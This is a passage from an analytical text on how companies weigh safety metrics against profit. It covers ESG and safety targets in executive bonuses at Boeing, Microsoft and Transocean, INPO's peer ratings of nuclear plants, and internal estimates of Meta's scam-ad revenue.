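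A board typically sets a target bonus as a percentage of salary, then multiplies it by a score that equals 100% if the executive exactly meets every goal. Boeing's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists a 2025 salary of $1.5 million for its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, along with a target bonus of $3 million and target stock awards of $17.5 million. (American public companies send shareholders a proxy statement before the annual meeting, and it must explain executives' pay.) Suppose the board had instead based 10% of the bonus on an ESG target and could pay anything from zero to double for that part. Ortberg could then have received between zero and $600,000 for it.

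| Result on the ESG target | Bonus from this target | Total pay | Change in total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed completely | $0 | $21.7 million | −1.4% |
| Met | $300,000 | $22.0 million | none |
| Exceeded by enough to earn double | $600,000 | $22.3 million | +1.4% |

If the stock awards were ordinary shares, a 1.7% fall in the share price would cost Ortberg as much as missing the target completely. So if meeting the target required spending that lowered the share price by 2%, he would earn more by missing it.

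Some boards instead use a modifier, which raises or lowers the whole bonus by up to, say, 10%. Others let a committee judge the ESG part, much as the bank let supervisors decide the ratings on its branch managers' scorecard.

### How often executives miss

Badawi and Bartlett (2024), in *ESG Overperformance?*, examined the 2023 proxy statements of S&P 500 companies and found that 315 (63%) tied some executive pay to an ESG target. All 23 energy companies did so, as did 27 of the 30 utilities. 304 companies put the target in the annual bonus, and only 48 put one in long-term stock awards.

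Among companies that disclosed the weight, ESG targets made up an average of 15% of the chief executive's target bonus, with a median of 10%. The bonus was about 18% of annual pay, so these targets affected about 2.5% of the total. ESG targets in stock awards affected a larger share of pay, but still less than 7%.

Badawi and Bartlett then recorded whether executives had missed, met or exceeded each target in the annual bonus. The table groups their counts.

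| Result for the year | Companies, ESG targets | Companies, financial targets |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeded all | 97 (39%) | 203 (42%) |
| Met all, or met some and exceeded the rest | 91 (37%) | 9 (2%) |
| Missed some | 53 (21%) | 160 (33%) |
| Missed all | 6 (2%) | 107 (22%) |
| Total | 247 | 479 |

Only 24% of companies missed at least one ESG target, while 56% missed at least one financial target. If companies had more ESG targets than financial ones, they would be less likely to miss all their ESG targets, which could make the bottom comparison misleading, but they should also be more likely to miss at least one.

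Most of the difference is in the second row. Executives exceeded all their ESG targets about as often as they exceeded all their financial ones, but they were far more likely to meet the ESG targets without exceeding them. A company almost never earns exactly the profit it aimed for. "Met" is a more natural result when the target is a task to complete or a committee judges the outcome, and in both cases a near miss is easy to overlook.

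Boards can judge such targets loosely, as Microsoft's did. In fiscal 2022 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had a target bonus of $7.5 million, 10% of which depended on culture, diversity and sustainability. The board decided that he had greatly exceeded its expectations and paid 165% of that part, or about $1.24 million. Its reasons included increases of no more than one percentage point each in the shares of Asian, Hispanic and Black employees. The next year it paid 110%, partly for carrying out layoffs with "a focus on dignity and respect for the impacted employees".

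### Good performance or easy targets

High success rates could mean that executives were doing excellent work on ESG or that weakly supervised managers were setting themselves easy targets. Badawi and Bartlett looked for evidence that would separate these explanations.

Companies' success in meeting all their ESG targets had no significant association with better ESG ratings beforehand or improved ratings afterward from any of three agencies, although one or the other would be expected if the work was excellent. Success also had no meaningful association with standard measures of managers' entrenchment or the chief executive's power, although it should have been more common where these were high if weak supervision was the cause. But shareholders cast more votes against executives' pay at companies that met all their ESG targets, and there was no such pattern for financial targets.

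Badawi and Bartlett think this favors the weak-supervision explanation, but the support is modest, since only one of the indicators of poor oversight fits. Shareholders might also vote against a plan that has just paid an ESG bonus in full because they dislike such bonuses in principle. Badawi and Bartlett acknowledge that the agencies' ratings may be poor measures of what companies do.

Of the 59 companies that missed at least one ESG target, over a third missed one for worker safety, typically a rate of recordable injuries that they also report to the federal workplace safety regulator. That share may partly reflect how common safety targets are. But Badawi and Bartlett also found that executives missed hard targets more often than discretionary ones, as one would expect if discretion makes targets easier to meet.

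Outsiders can seldom assess the environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals in executive pay plans. Federal rules let a company withhold its targets if disclosing them would harm it competitively. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argued in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022) that ESG pay may enrich executives at shareholders' expense. According to Badawi and Bartlett, Bebchuk and Tallarita found that virtually no company with such pay disclosed enough for an outsider to assess the goals.

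### The case for formulas

A more favorable result comes from *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (Cohen and colleagues, 2023), which studied public companies around the world and found that those adding ESG measures to executive pay improved their ESG performance. This summary of the result is from *Implicit versus Explicit Contracting in Executive Compensation for Environmental and Social Performance* by Michaely, Schmid and Wang (2024), who suspected that the effect differed between types of plan.

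Michaely and colleagues collected 52,690 proxy statements from American companies for 2006 to 2021. They called a pay plan explicit if it had at least one numerical target and a fixed formula linking the result to pay. Xcel Energy, for instance, grants its chief executive shares based on how much the company reduces its carbon dioxide emissions. A plan was implicit if its targets were all qualitative or the board decided how much a result affected pay. Apple asks its executives to advance its environmental values and lets a committee decide how this affects their pay. About 41% of the plans were explicit.

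Michaely and colleagues compared companies with themselves over time and found that greenhouse gas emissions relative to company size were 20% lower at companies with explicit emissions targets. Companies with implicit targets showed no improvement. But implicit targets did at least as well as explicit ones for goals that are hard to measure. For example, companies with implicit targets for managing talent scored 8.5% higher on an agency's talent rating than companies with no such target.

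This roughly fits Holmström and Milgrom's model, which puts more weight on measures with less noise. It also doesn't contradict Badawi and Bartlett, who asked whether *meeting* the targets was associated with better ratings, while Michaely and colleagues asked whether *having* targets was. A company could set a demanding emissions target, narrowly miss it and still pollute much less than before.

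The emissions result may overstate the bonus's effect. A utility that has already decided to close a coal plant can offer its chief executive a bonus for emissions cuts that would happen anyway. Michaely and colleagues found that ratings improved only after companies introduced ESG pay, which makes it less likely that the improvement came first. But a scheduled plant closure would produce the same pattern, and they acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect.

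Their pay figures also support part of Bebchuk and Tallarita's complaint. Chief executives with implicit plans for hard-to-measure goals earned 6.4% more than those without ESG pay, and better performance did not explain the difference. Explicit plans did not raise pay.

Michaely and colleagues recommend explicit targets for injury rates, which companies can count. Transocean, an offshore drilling company, already had one in 2010.

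### Transocean's safety bonus for 2010

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a Transocean rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven people, nine of them Transocean employees. Transocean (2011) still told its shareholders that, by its own two measures, 2010 was "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". Fortune (2011) reported that five executives received bonuses totaling $898,282.

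Safety had a 25% weight in the bonus, split equally between two measures. One was the *total recordable incident rate*, the number of work injuries and illnesses needing more than first aid for every 200,000 hours worked. A death counts the same in this rate as a cut that needs stitches. Transocean's staff worked 40.4 million hours in 2010, so each death added only about 0.005 to the rate. The rate that year was 0.74, against a target of 0.73. Without the nine deaths, it would have been about 0.70.

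The other measure, the *total potential severity rate*, scored each accident by how bad it could have been, from 1 point for minor first aid to 30 for a death. A dropped tool that might have killed someone could therefore score as much as a death. This is sensible if the aim is to learn from near misses. But the year's accidents added up to 7,133 points, and nine deaths at 30 points each would be 270, less than 4% of the total. The measure came out 7% better than its target. The manager responsible for the rig or site where an accident happened scored it first, although the company had a review process.

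Both measures mostly track common accidents, such as falls and dropped objects. Reducing these accidents is a real improvement, but it is weak evidence that a crew can keep a well under control.

The formula would have paid 115% of the target amount for safety. The board's pay committee, on the recommendation of the chief executive, Steven Newman, reduced the injury-rate half to zero and paid the other half in full. The table compares this decision with the committee's decisions in the two previous years.

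| Year | Recordable incident rate | Employee deaths | What the committee did | Bonus as a share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.86 | 2 | Cancelled the safety part | 87.4% |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 4 | Cancelled the whole bonus | 0% |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 9 | Cancelled half of the safety part | 44.8% |

The incident rate improved every year while deaths rose. The committee overrode the formula three times in a row, adjusting the result downward each time, so it knew the formula could not be relied on to account for deaths. But it treated nine deaths more leniently than four. It had justified its 2009 decision by citing the short time between deaths in four different regions. Under that reasoning, one terrible accident looks better than several smaller ones.

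The safety bonuses were small. The executives earned nothing for financial performance in 2010. Safety contributed about 17 of the 44.8 percentage points, and a new software system contributed the rest. Cancelling the remaining half of the safety part would have cost Newman about $150,000 in a year when his stock awards had a target value of $5.4 million. After public criticism, the executives said they would give their safety bonuses, about $250,000 in all, to the victims' families, according to SkyTruth's *Transocean Donates Bonuses to Victim’s Families* (2011). Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission twice pressed Transocean to justify its "best year" statement, and the company proposed a fuller explanation.

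A rule that cancels the safety bonus after any death would have removed the inconsistency, and deaths are much harder to hide than injuries. But Transocean had deaths in all three years, and executives who expect to lose the safety bonus every year have no reason to work for it. A better plan might cancel the bonus after a death and otherwise base it on something closer to the cause of a disaster, such as overdue repairs to the equipment that controls a well.

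### Boeing after the door plug accident

On January 5, 2024, a door plug panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 flown by Alaska Airlines. Dave Calhoun, then Boeing's chief executive, declined a $2.8 million bonus the following month, according to Fortune (2024). The board also changed the pay plan, as detailed in passages quoted in *How Boeing's Proxy Describes Current-Year Compensation Changes* (Dunshee, 2024). In 2023, 25% of each division's bonus score was based on operations and 75% on financial results. For 2024, the board raised the operational share to 60% in the commercial airplane division and limited operational measures across the company to safety and quality.

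The board also made part of executives' long-term stock awards depend on Boeing running a survey on safety culture and setting limits that would trigger a safety assessment before a plane moved down the production line. That part would shrink by a quarter if Boeing didn't complete both tasks by the end of 2024, and would be worth nothing if it took until after 2025. Both tasks are worthwhile, but a company can finish them on time and still build defective planes. The board also cut the value of that year's stock awards by about 22%, to match the fall in the share price since the accident.

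Boeing's *2025 Investor Update* (2025) lists 2024 bonus scores of 0% for commercial airplanes, 0% for defense and 56% for services. Unless the committee overrode the formula, the zero for commercial airplanes implies that the safety and financial measures both scored zero. In that case, the 60% weight did not affect pay in the only year it applied, because any weighting would have produced zero.

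For 2025 Boeing gave the whole company a single score, based 80% on financial results and 20% on "safety and execution", which includes keeping development programs on schedule. The board set no weights within the 20% and judged it as a whole. Boeing's *2026 Investor Update* (2026) breaks down the result.

| Part of the score | Weight | Result, where 100% is on target | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
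| Free cash flow | 40% | 190% | 76 |
| Core earnings per share | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| Revenue | 20% | 200% | 40 |
| Safety and execution | 20% | 75% | 15 |
| Total | 100% | | 131 |

Boeing fell short of its target for safety and execution, but executives still received 131% of their target bonuses. Under the commercial division's 2024 weights, the same results would have paid 103%, and Ortberg would have received $3.09 million instead of $3.93 million. The shortfall may have had little to do with safety. Boeing reports less rework and an injury rate slightly better than its target, but also delays in getting three versions of the 737 certified. The board judged all of this together, so shareholders can't tell how much it paid for safety alone.

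The accident cost some executives far more through their stock awards. Performance shares, which made up 55% of these executives' long-term awards for 2023, paid nothing because Boeing fell far short of its three-year goal for free cash flow, the cash left after running and equipping the business. Boeing attributes this mainly to the slowdown in production after the accident, a strike in 2024 and trouble with fixed-price programs. Tying pay to a purely financial measure can therefore reduce it severely when work is unsafe, but only after something has gone wrong in public, so defects that nobody notices would not reduce executives' pay.

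### Security in Microsoft's bonus plan

Microsoft has also made security part of its chief executive's bonus. According to Fintool, a financial data company, 30% of Satya Nadella's bonus for fiscal 2025 depended on three operational areas: security, culture, and a category for products, customers and stakeholders. Those areas together scored 151.67%, and financial results scored 117%. His bonus was $9.555 million, or 127.4% of his target.

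The combined score is a poor measure of security performance. If the three areas counted equally, security could have been merely on target while the other two averaged about 178%. Equal weighting would also tie only $750,000 of Nadella's $7.5 million target bonus to security.

Nadella's performance stock awards for that year depended on revenue-related measures for cloud computing, consumer services and Xbox, but not on security. Xbox content and services counted for 15%. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, reports that Nadella's total pay fell to $90.6 million in fiscal 2026 because of weaker Xbox revenue. A $750,000 security target would be less than 1% of that total.

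### What companies removed

Diversity targets were among the first that companies removed from bonus plans. Badawi and Bartlett cite a July 2024 *Financial Times* report that companies were dropping them under pressure from conservatives. Many boards had probably adopted ESG pay because large investors asked for it, so they had less reason to keep it once investors lost interest. At Microsoft, diversity and sustainability counted toward the bonus in fiscal 2022, but neither appears in the names of the three operational areas for fiscal 2025. They may still count within those broader categories, where they would be even harder to check.

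Boeing's changes are more informative because nobody was campaigning against airplane safety. Boeing said shareholders encouraged it in 2025 to keep linking pay to safety. But it had already replaced the commercial division's 60% weight for safety and quality with a 20% weight for safety and execution together, and it kept the 20% weight for 2026. Boeing also dropped the safety condition on stock awards. The 2025 awards depended on the share price and on staying with the company, and the 2026 performance shares depend on cash flow and shareholder returns.

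Boeing said it wanted a single score to unite its workforce. It was also short of cash, having spent $14.3 billion more than it brought in during 2024, and free cash flow became the largest item in the new plan. The heavy weight on safety had lasted one year. A safety target can evidently lose most of its weight without any opposition if the emergency eases while the company is short of money.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft manufacturing, gave Boeing a stronger incentive than the bonus did. It had capped 737 MAX production, and Boeing needed its approval to build more. Boeing and the FAA developed six indicators of production health, including hours of rework per airplane and work left unfinished when a plane leaves the factory. Boeing kept them within agreed limits, and in late 2025 the FAA agreed to a higher cap. The same indicators count toward the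 20% of the bonus for safety and execution. But if they had worsened, the FAA might have kept the lower cap, which would have limited the revenue and cash flow that determine most of the other 80%.

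## Peer ratings of nuclear power plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order an American nuclear plant to stop producing electricity, much as the FAA could limit how many airplanes Boeing built. Since 1979, the plants' owners have also funded a private overseer, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and rates each plant. INPO's ratings are probably the strongest candidate for a safety metric that has kept its influence under commercial pressure.

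In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the utilities founded INPO before the end of the year. Until then each had largely kept to itself, as Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The accident convinced them that the least careful operator could ruin the rest, because the public would not distinguish one company's reactors from another's. The blogger Jack Devanney points out that the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents, also in effect makes the plants one another's insurers.

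An invented example shows why utilities would pay to have each other inspected. One utility can save $3 million a year by putting off maintenance, which adds 1 in 10,000 to its yearly chance of a serious accident. The accident would cost that utility $10 billion and the other owners $40 billion in closed plants and new rules. Putting off the work therefore adds $1 million a year to the utility's own expected losses, which is less than it saves. It adds $4 million a year to the other owners' expected losses, so they have good reason to stop it. In the multitask model, pressure from the other owners adds their losses to B2, the value of safety to the company, but not the harm to people who live near the plant.

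### How a plant gets its rating

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes its methods in a chapter it wrote for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. INPO has 22 members and a budget of about $110 million. It sends an inspection team to each plant about every two years. Full teams have traditionally had 18 to 25 people, including staff from other operators. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. The inspection team watches control room crews handle simulated emergencies and examines maintenance, training and management. INPO then gives the plant a score from 1 (best) to 5, and the utility's chief executive hears the results in person.

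Chief executives also hear the ratings of each other's plants. Around 2010, INPO's president gathered them in a private room at an annual conference and went through the ratings of every site. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants rated 1, about 40% of the total. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, called the chief executives' involvement "the key to the success of INPO", according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

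A chief executive can dismiss an internal risk officer's warning as excessive caution more easily than a warning from people who run the same kind of plant and would suffer from an accident at the chief executive's plant. INPO's reporting line also helps, because no single company can dismiss its president or cut its budget. The risk officer in Wells Fargo's Community Bank lacked that protection. INPO is still hardly independent of the industry, since its board consists mostly of utility chief executives.

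The ratings also affect insurance premiums. Most of the industry insures its plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities own together. INPO gives NEIL its evaluation reports, and plants with better ratings pay lower premiums. As a condition of coverage, NEIL also requires a plant owner to belong to INPO or show that it has equivalent oversight. Every American operator has stayed a member since INPO began.

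If a utility doesn't respond to criticism, INPO can take the matter to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. INPO has no power to close a plant.

### Peach Bottom

INPO tested its authority at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a letter to the company's board. Austin, a company executive, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

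| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO found declining performance and told the company's two top executives |
| December 1985 | INPO gave the plant a 5, the lowest rating |
| October 1986 | The rating improved to 4 |
| March 31, 1987 | The NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports of operators sleeping on shift |
| August 1987 | INPO told a committee of the board that improvements under the company's recovery plan were unlikely to last |
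| September 1987 | INPO gave the plant a 5 again |
| January 1988 | Pate wrote to the board |

The plant ran for another 15 months after the first rating of 5. The company, which had drawn up an improvement program in 1985, responded with another in 1986 and put the manager of Limerick, its better plant, in charge of both. But Austin conceded that none of this had changed the attitudes that led to the shutdown.

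The rating also didn't reflect the worst of the problem, and had improved to 4 less than six months before the shutdown. The company's investigators later heard allegations that nearly all the control room operators had been asleep or inattentive at some point in the preceding months, and that on one occasion everyone in the control room was asleep. INPO's 1986 evaluation blamed many incidents on poor supervision of operators, but six General Electric engineers whom the company had assigned to the shifts exposed the sleeping. Engineers who work nights at a plant for months will see things that inspectors miss on scheduled visits. The six first told Philadelphia Electric's managers, and when nothing changed they told the NRC.

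INPO had more influence once Peach Bottom was closed. Philadelphia Electric wanted to treat the trouble as a local problem with the operators. Pate wrote to the board that corporate management was at fault, and that the company had removed people at the plant but apparently nobody at headquarters. He also asked the board to share his letter with NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC, all of whom could make continued resistance expensive. Several top executives lost their jobs, and Peach Bottom became a symbol in the industry of what INPO could do.

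The NRC voted to allow a restart in April 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, the shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including replacement power, changes to the plant and its share of a $1.25 million fine. The fine was the largest in the NRC's history, but it made up at most half a percent of the total. Losing production was a far stronger threat than the fine, and only the NRC could force the plant to shut down. INPO contributed by telling the board that a plan good enough for the regulator would not fix the company.

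### Whether a stronger profit motive made plants less safe

According to Claims Journal, American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s. INPO was not the only cause of this increase, since operators were also gaining experience and the NRC was regulating them throughout. But the figures suggest that a good rating and a good profit often require the same work. The ratings' long survival is therefore a little less impressive, because chief executives may seldom have had to give up much money for them.

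From the late 1990s, about half of the country's reactors were sold by utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity at market prices. These sales offer a test of what happens when the profit motive gets stronger. A regulated utility could generally recover its costs from customers, while a commercial owner's profit depended on how many days the reactor ran. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

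*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared the change in safety at the sold plants with the change at those that stayed with regulated utilities. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect the whole industry. Suppose emergency shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at the sold plants and from 1.0 to 0.8 at the others. The estimated effect of the sales would be a reduction of 0.2, because the other 0.2 occurred in both groups. The analysis also allowed for differences in the plants' size and technology.

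In a shorter account of the work, Hausman (2014) lists four safety measures: unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. All four fell at the sold plants relative to other plants, although the estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found that generation at the sold plants also increased, by 10 percentage points.

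Hausman's explanation is that safety problems cause outages, and a commercial owner loses more from an outage. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, says recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). The new owners therefore had a financial reason to improve maintenance, whatever they thought about safety.

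This improvement may not be real. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply in the same journal. A result that depends on two years is weak evidence that commercial ownership makes plants safer, but Lei and Tsai did not report that commercial ownership made plants more dangerous, which was the original fear.

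The comparison also can't show how commercial owners would behave without oversight, because both groups of plants belonged to INPO and answered to the NRC. Hausman thinks the result depends heavily on a regulator that can close unsafe plants, and might not hold for a plant about to close permanently, because its owner has little future profit to protect. The measures can't directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. An owner who wants to avoid outages will repair a pump that keeps causing the reactor to shut down, but may be slower to look for damage that doesn't interrupt production.

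### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the six-inch-thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten away the metal. GAO (2004), the audit office of Congress, called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since Three Mile Island. NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* notes that the hole caused no problems while the reactor was running, so the owner, FirstEnergy, had lost no production because of it.

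The plant had shown plenty of warning signs. Workers had to clean its air coolers nine times in 1999, after several years of not needing to, according to Nuclear Engineering International. FirstEnergy acknowledged that its staff had noticed such problems individually but had not connected them. During a refueling shutdown in 2000, an NRC inspector based at the plant was shown rust and boric acid on the lid.

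By late 2001, operators of similar plants had found cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor lid. According to a report from NIRS, a group that opposes nuclear power, the NRC prepared an order to close Davis-Besse for inspection by December 31. FirstEnergy wanted to run the plant until its planned refueling at the end of March. The NRC shelved the order and let the plant run until February 16, almost seven weeks past the original deadline.

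FirstEnergy's own investigators, led by Steve Loehlein, later blamed "a focus on production, established by management", combined with doing the minimum that regulations required, in a set of slides titled *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*. An NRC task force found that the damage was preventable and faulted the NRC, the wider industry and the plant's owner, according to a summary titled *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

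INPO was part of that industry. Davis-Besse was a member plant that INPO evaluated regularly, and it faced the same peer pressure that had worked on other plants, but its managers still put production ahead of an inspection. Peer pressure only works on problems that peers know about. INPO learned from such cases, and in 2003 it began sending teams to look specifically for leaks and corrosion in this type of reactor.

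### Secret ratings

INPO keeps its reports and ratings from the public and forbids its members to share them. It argues that staff speak frankly to inspectors only if the information stays private. This is plausible, since an engineer who expects a mistake to come up in the newspaper or in court might not mention it. INPO must still make sure that the NRC hears of any violation of federal rules.

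Unlike the private reports that Wisconsin's hospitals received, INPO's ratings reach the chief executive's peers. Ratings may therefore not need to be public if the people whose opinion matters most to the executive see them.

But secrecy makes INPO hard to judge. Outsiders can't check whether low ratings predict accidents, or how often a low rating led a utility to spend money. They can read Pate's letter about Peach Bottom only because the company passed it to a public agency. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has also questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the companies it inspects fund it.

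INPO sorts plants into categories by how much attention they need, and it wants 90% of them in the category that needs the least by 2030. Just under 70% were there in January 2026, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). INPO decides which plants qualify, so it could reach the target because plants improve or because it grades them more generously, and the public would have trouble telling which.

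The NRC sees more than the public does. INPO's head, Robert Willard, said at a conference in March 2026 that INPO had not been very transparent with the NRC 13 years earlier but was now much more so. In the transcript, NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, also cites the industry's high performance as a reason for confidence in changes to the agency's programs. Camacho reports that these changes include a plan to reduce inspections. Fewer inspections may be reasonable for plants with excellent records, but INPO could not close Peach Bottom, and Hausman warned that the safety record of commercial owners might not survive weaker regulation.

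### Why other industries have trouble copying INPO

INPO's members are few enough to meet in one room, and each has a lot to lose from another's accident. Companies in most industries don't share this kind of risk. A bank whose rival mistreats customers may gain some of those customers, so it has little reason to pay for inspecting the rival's branches.

Much of the equipment at nuclear plants is also similar, so an engineer from one plant can judge the maintenance at another. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, American officials and oil executives discussed a version of INPO for offshore drilling. Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, observed that oil companies keep moving to new places and adopting new equipment. Michael Bromwich, the government's offshore drilling regulator, warned that oil companies might not want competitors' staff to see proprietary technology. Nuclear utilities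 had less reason to keep secrets from one another, particularly in INPO's early years, when few competed for customers.

New companies are now weakening these conditions within the nuclear industry. Nine companies were in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors in April 2026, and Camacho found that only one, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join that year. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit, partly because INPO developed its methods for large reactors and the NRC had not yet settled its own rules for very small ones. Place told Gallier that some developers want to protect their designs, so INPO is negotiating confidentiality agreements with them.

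A company with no operating reactors also has less to lose from an accident elsewhere than a utility that owns ten. Utilities would suffer from an accident at a startup's reactor, so they have good reason to want startups to join INPO, but they can't compel them to. Insurers may have more success, because they consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

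## Scam advertising and user safety at Meta

Meta gets paid for fraudulent ads on Facebook and Instagram, which it owns, while the people who fall for them bear most of the loss. Nuclear utilities, by contrast, inspect one another because an accident at one plant would cost them all money. Reuters described internal Meta documents about this advertising in articles from November and December 2025, collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta's staff had estimated how much fraud there was and how much revenue it brought in. They had also written down how much revenue the company was willing to give up to reduce it, which companies seldom do.

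### What a trust-and-safety team measures

Companies that publish other people's posts and ads usually have a *trust-and-safety* team, which Meta calls "integrity". The team writes the rules on what users may post, builds software to detect violations, judges doubtful cases, and handles users' reports and appeals.

The team's main measure of harm is *prevalence*, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Reviewers estimate it by judging what users saw in a random sample of views. If 10 of 10,000 sampled views showed a scam, the prevalence of scams is about 0.1%. Counting views makes more sense than counting posts, because a scam that a million people see does more harm than one that nobody sees.

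The measured prevalence of scams depends on how the company writes its rules. In 2024 the Singapore police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke its rules. They wrote that the rest "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". These included offers of fake concert tickets and job ads from people impersonating large technology companies. A prevalence figure based on those rules would have missed more than three quarters of the scams the police sent.

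Some other figures are easier to collect but less informative. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that Meta itself detected more than 99% of the resellers' ad accounts it found breaking its fraud rules. That figure leaves out the accounts nobody found, just as Wells Fargo's 1% included only the employees who got caught. Counts of removed ads are also hard to interpret, because a platform with more scams has more to remove. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* reports that Meta removed 134 million pieces of scam advertising in most of 2025, while Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024, and takes the gap as a sign that Meta does worse. Prevalence would be a better comparison, but Platformer notes that no platform publishes it for scams.

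Platforms also use prevalence to test new features. They typically give a feature to a random group of users and compare that group with other users on engagement, such as time spent, and on harm. Engagement is much easier to measure because computers record it for every user, while people have to judge each sampled view for harm.

Suppose a new feature raises the prevalence of harmful content from 0.1% to 0.12%. If reviewers judge 10,000 views from users without the feature and 10,000 from users with it, they will find about 10 harmful views in the first group and 12 in the second, a difference that chance alone often produces. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, they would need to judge about 430,000 views from each group. A launch test can therefore show a clear gain in engagement and no detectable increase in harm, even when the feature does increase harm. The multitask model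 took the variance due to luck in a safety measure as given. A platform can reduce that variance, but only by paying for more reviewers.

### The news feed change of 2018

In January 2018 Facebook changed its news feed, the stream of posts each user sees, to favor posts likely to draw comments and reshares, which it called "meaningful social interactions". In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported from leaked documents that Facebook's own researchers had found the new ranking rewarded angry posts. They had also found that misinformation and violent material were unusually common among reshared posts.

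Staff proposed that Facebook stop favoring posts predicted to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for posts about health and politics, and in 2020 staff suggested doing it more widely. According to a manager's notes, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was willing to test the idea but not to launch it if it substantially reduced interactions. Facebook told the Journal that people will exploit any ranking system, and that its integrity team worked to limit the damage.

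Zuckerberg's condition was a *guardrail*, a limit that one metric may not cross while another is being improved. It protected engagement from a safety measure, although guardrails can also protect users from a push for growth. The interactions at risk included the angry reshares that worried the researchers, so part of the remedy's benefit counted as a loss under the guardrail. A company can still reasonably ask what would be lost through a remedy, and users presumably enjoy many of the interactions that would disappear.

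### The estimate that a tenth of revenue was prohibited

In late 2024 Meta's staff projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. They also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and that these ads earned Meta about $7 billion a year.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said it counted many legitimate ads and that Meta had later found the true share to be lower, but he declined to give a new figure. Meta told Platformer only that fraud accounted for less than 10% of revenue. Stone also said Meta made the estimate to check its planned spending on safety, which it then carried out. That purpose could have inflated the estimate, because staff who want a bigger budget may well prefer a broad definition of the problem.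 Executives still used it to set their targets. After a meeting with Zuckerberg in October 2024, they aimed to cut the share to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027.

Meeting Meta's safety target could have cost the company a lot of money, but the target was modest, since 5.8% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion is still nearly $12 billion. Executives had chosen what they called a moderate approach and concentrated on countries where they feared regulators would act soon. One concern was that suddenly losing what staff called "violating revenue" would upset the company's business projections. Commercial pressure was also high, because Meta planned to spend as much as $72 billion on capital projects in 2025, and Zuckerberg had told investors that its existing business could pay for its AI data centers.

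Staff expected regulators to fine the company up to $1 billion over scam ads. In a November 2024 document, they wrote that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam ads that carried "higher legal risk", almost certainly more than any settlement with regulators would cost. According to the same document, the company's leaders decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy. If the staff's figures were right, though, the value of safety to the company (B2 in the multitask model) was small compared with the revenue at stake, however much the victims lost.

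### Bans, strikes and higher prices

Meta's software estimates how likely an advertiser is to be committing fraud, and the company bans the advertiser only if the estimate is at least 95%. Of every 20 advertisers who score exactly 95%, 19 are frauds and one is honest. If the company is undecided about banning advertisers at this threshold, it must think that wrongly banning one honest business is as bad as leaving 19 frauds in place.

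A high threshold for bans has some merit, because a ban can ruin a small shop that finds its customers on Facebook. Short of a ban, Meta could hold suspicious advertisers' ads until they prove who they are. If the software gives 1,000 advertisers a 90% chance of being frauds and the scores are accurate, about 900 of them are frauds, and holding all their ads would delay the roughly 100 honest ones.

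Meta blocked a small advertiser only after it had been flagged for financial fraud at least eight times. Some bigger spenders, which Meta called "High Value Accounts", could get more than 500 strikes and keep advertising.

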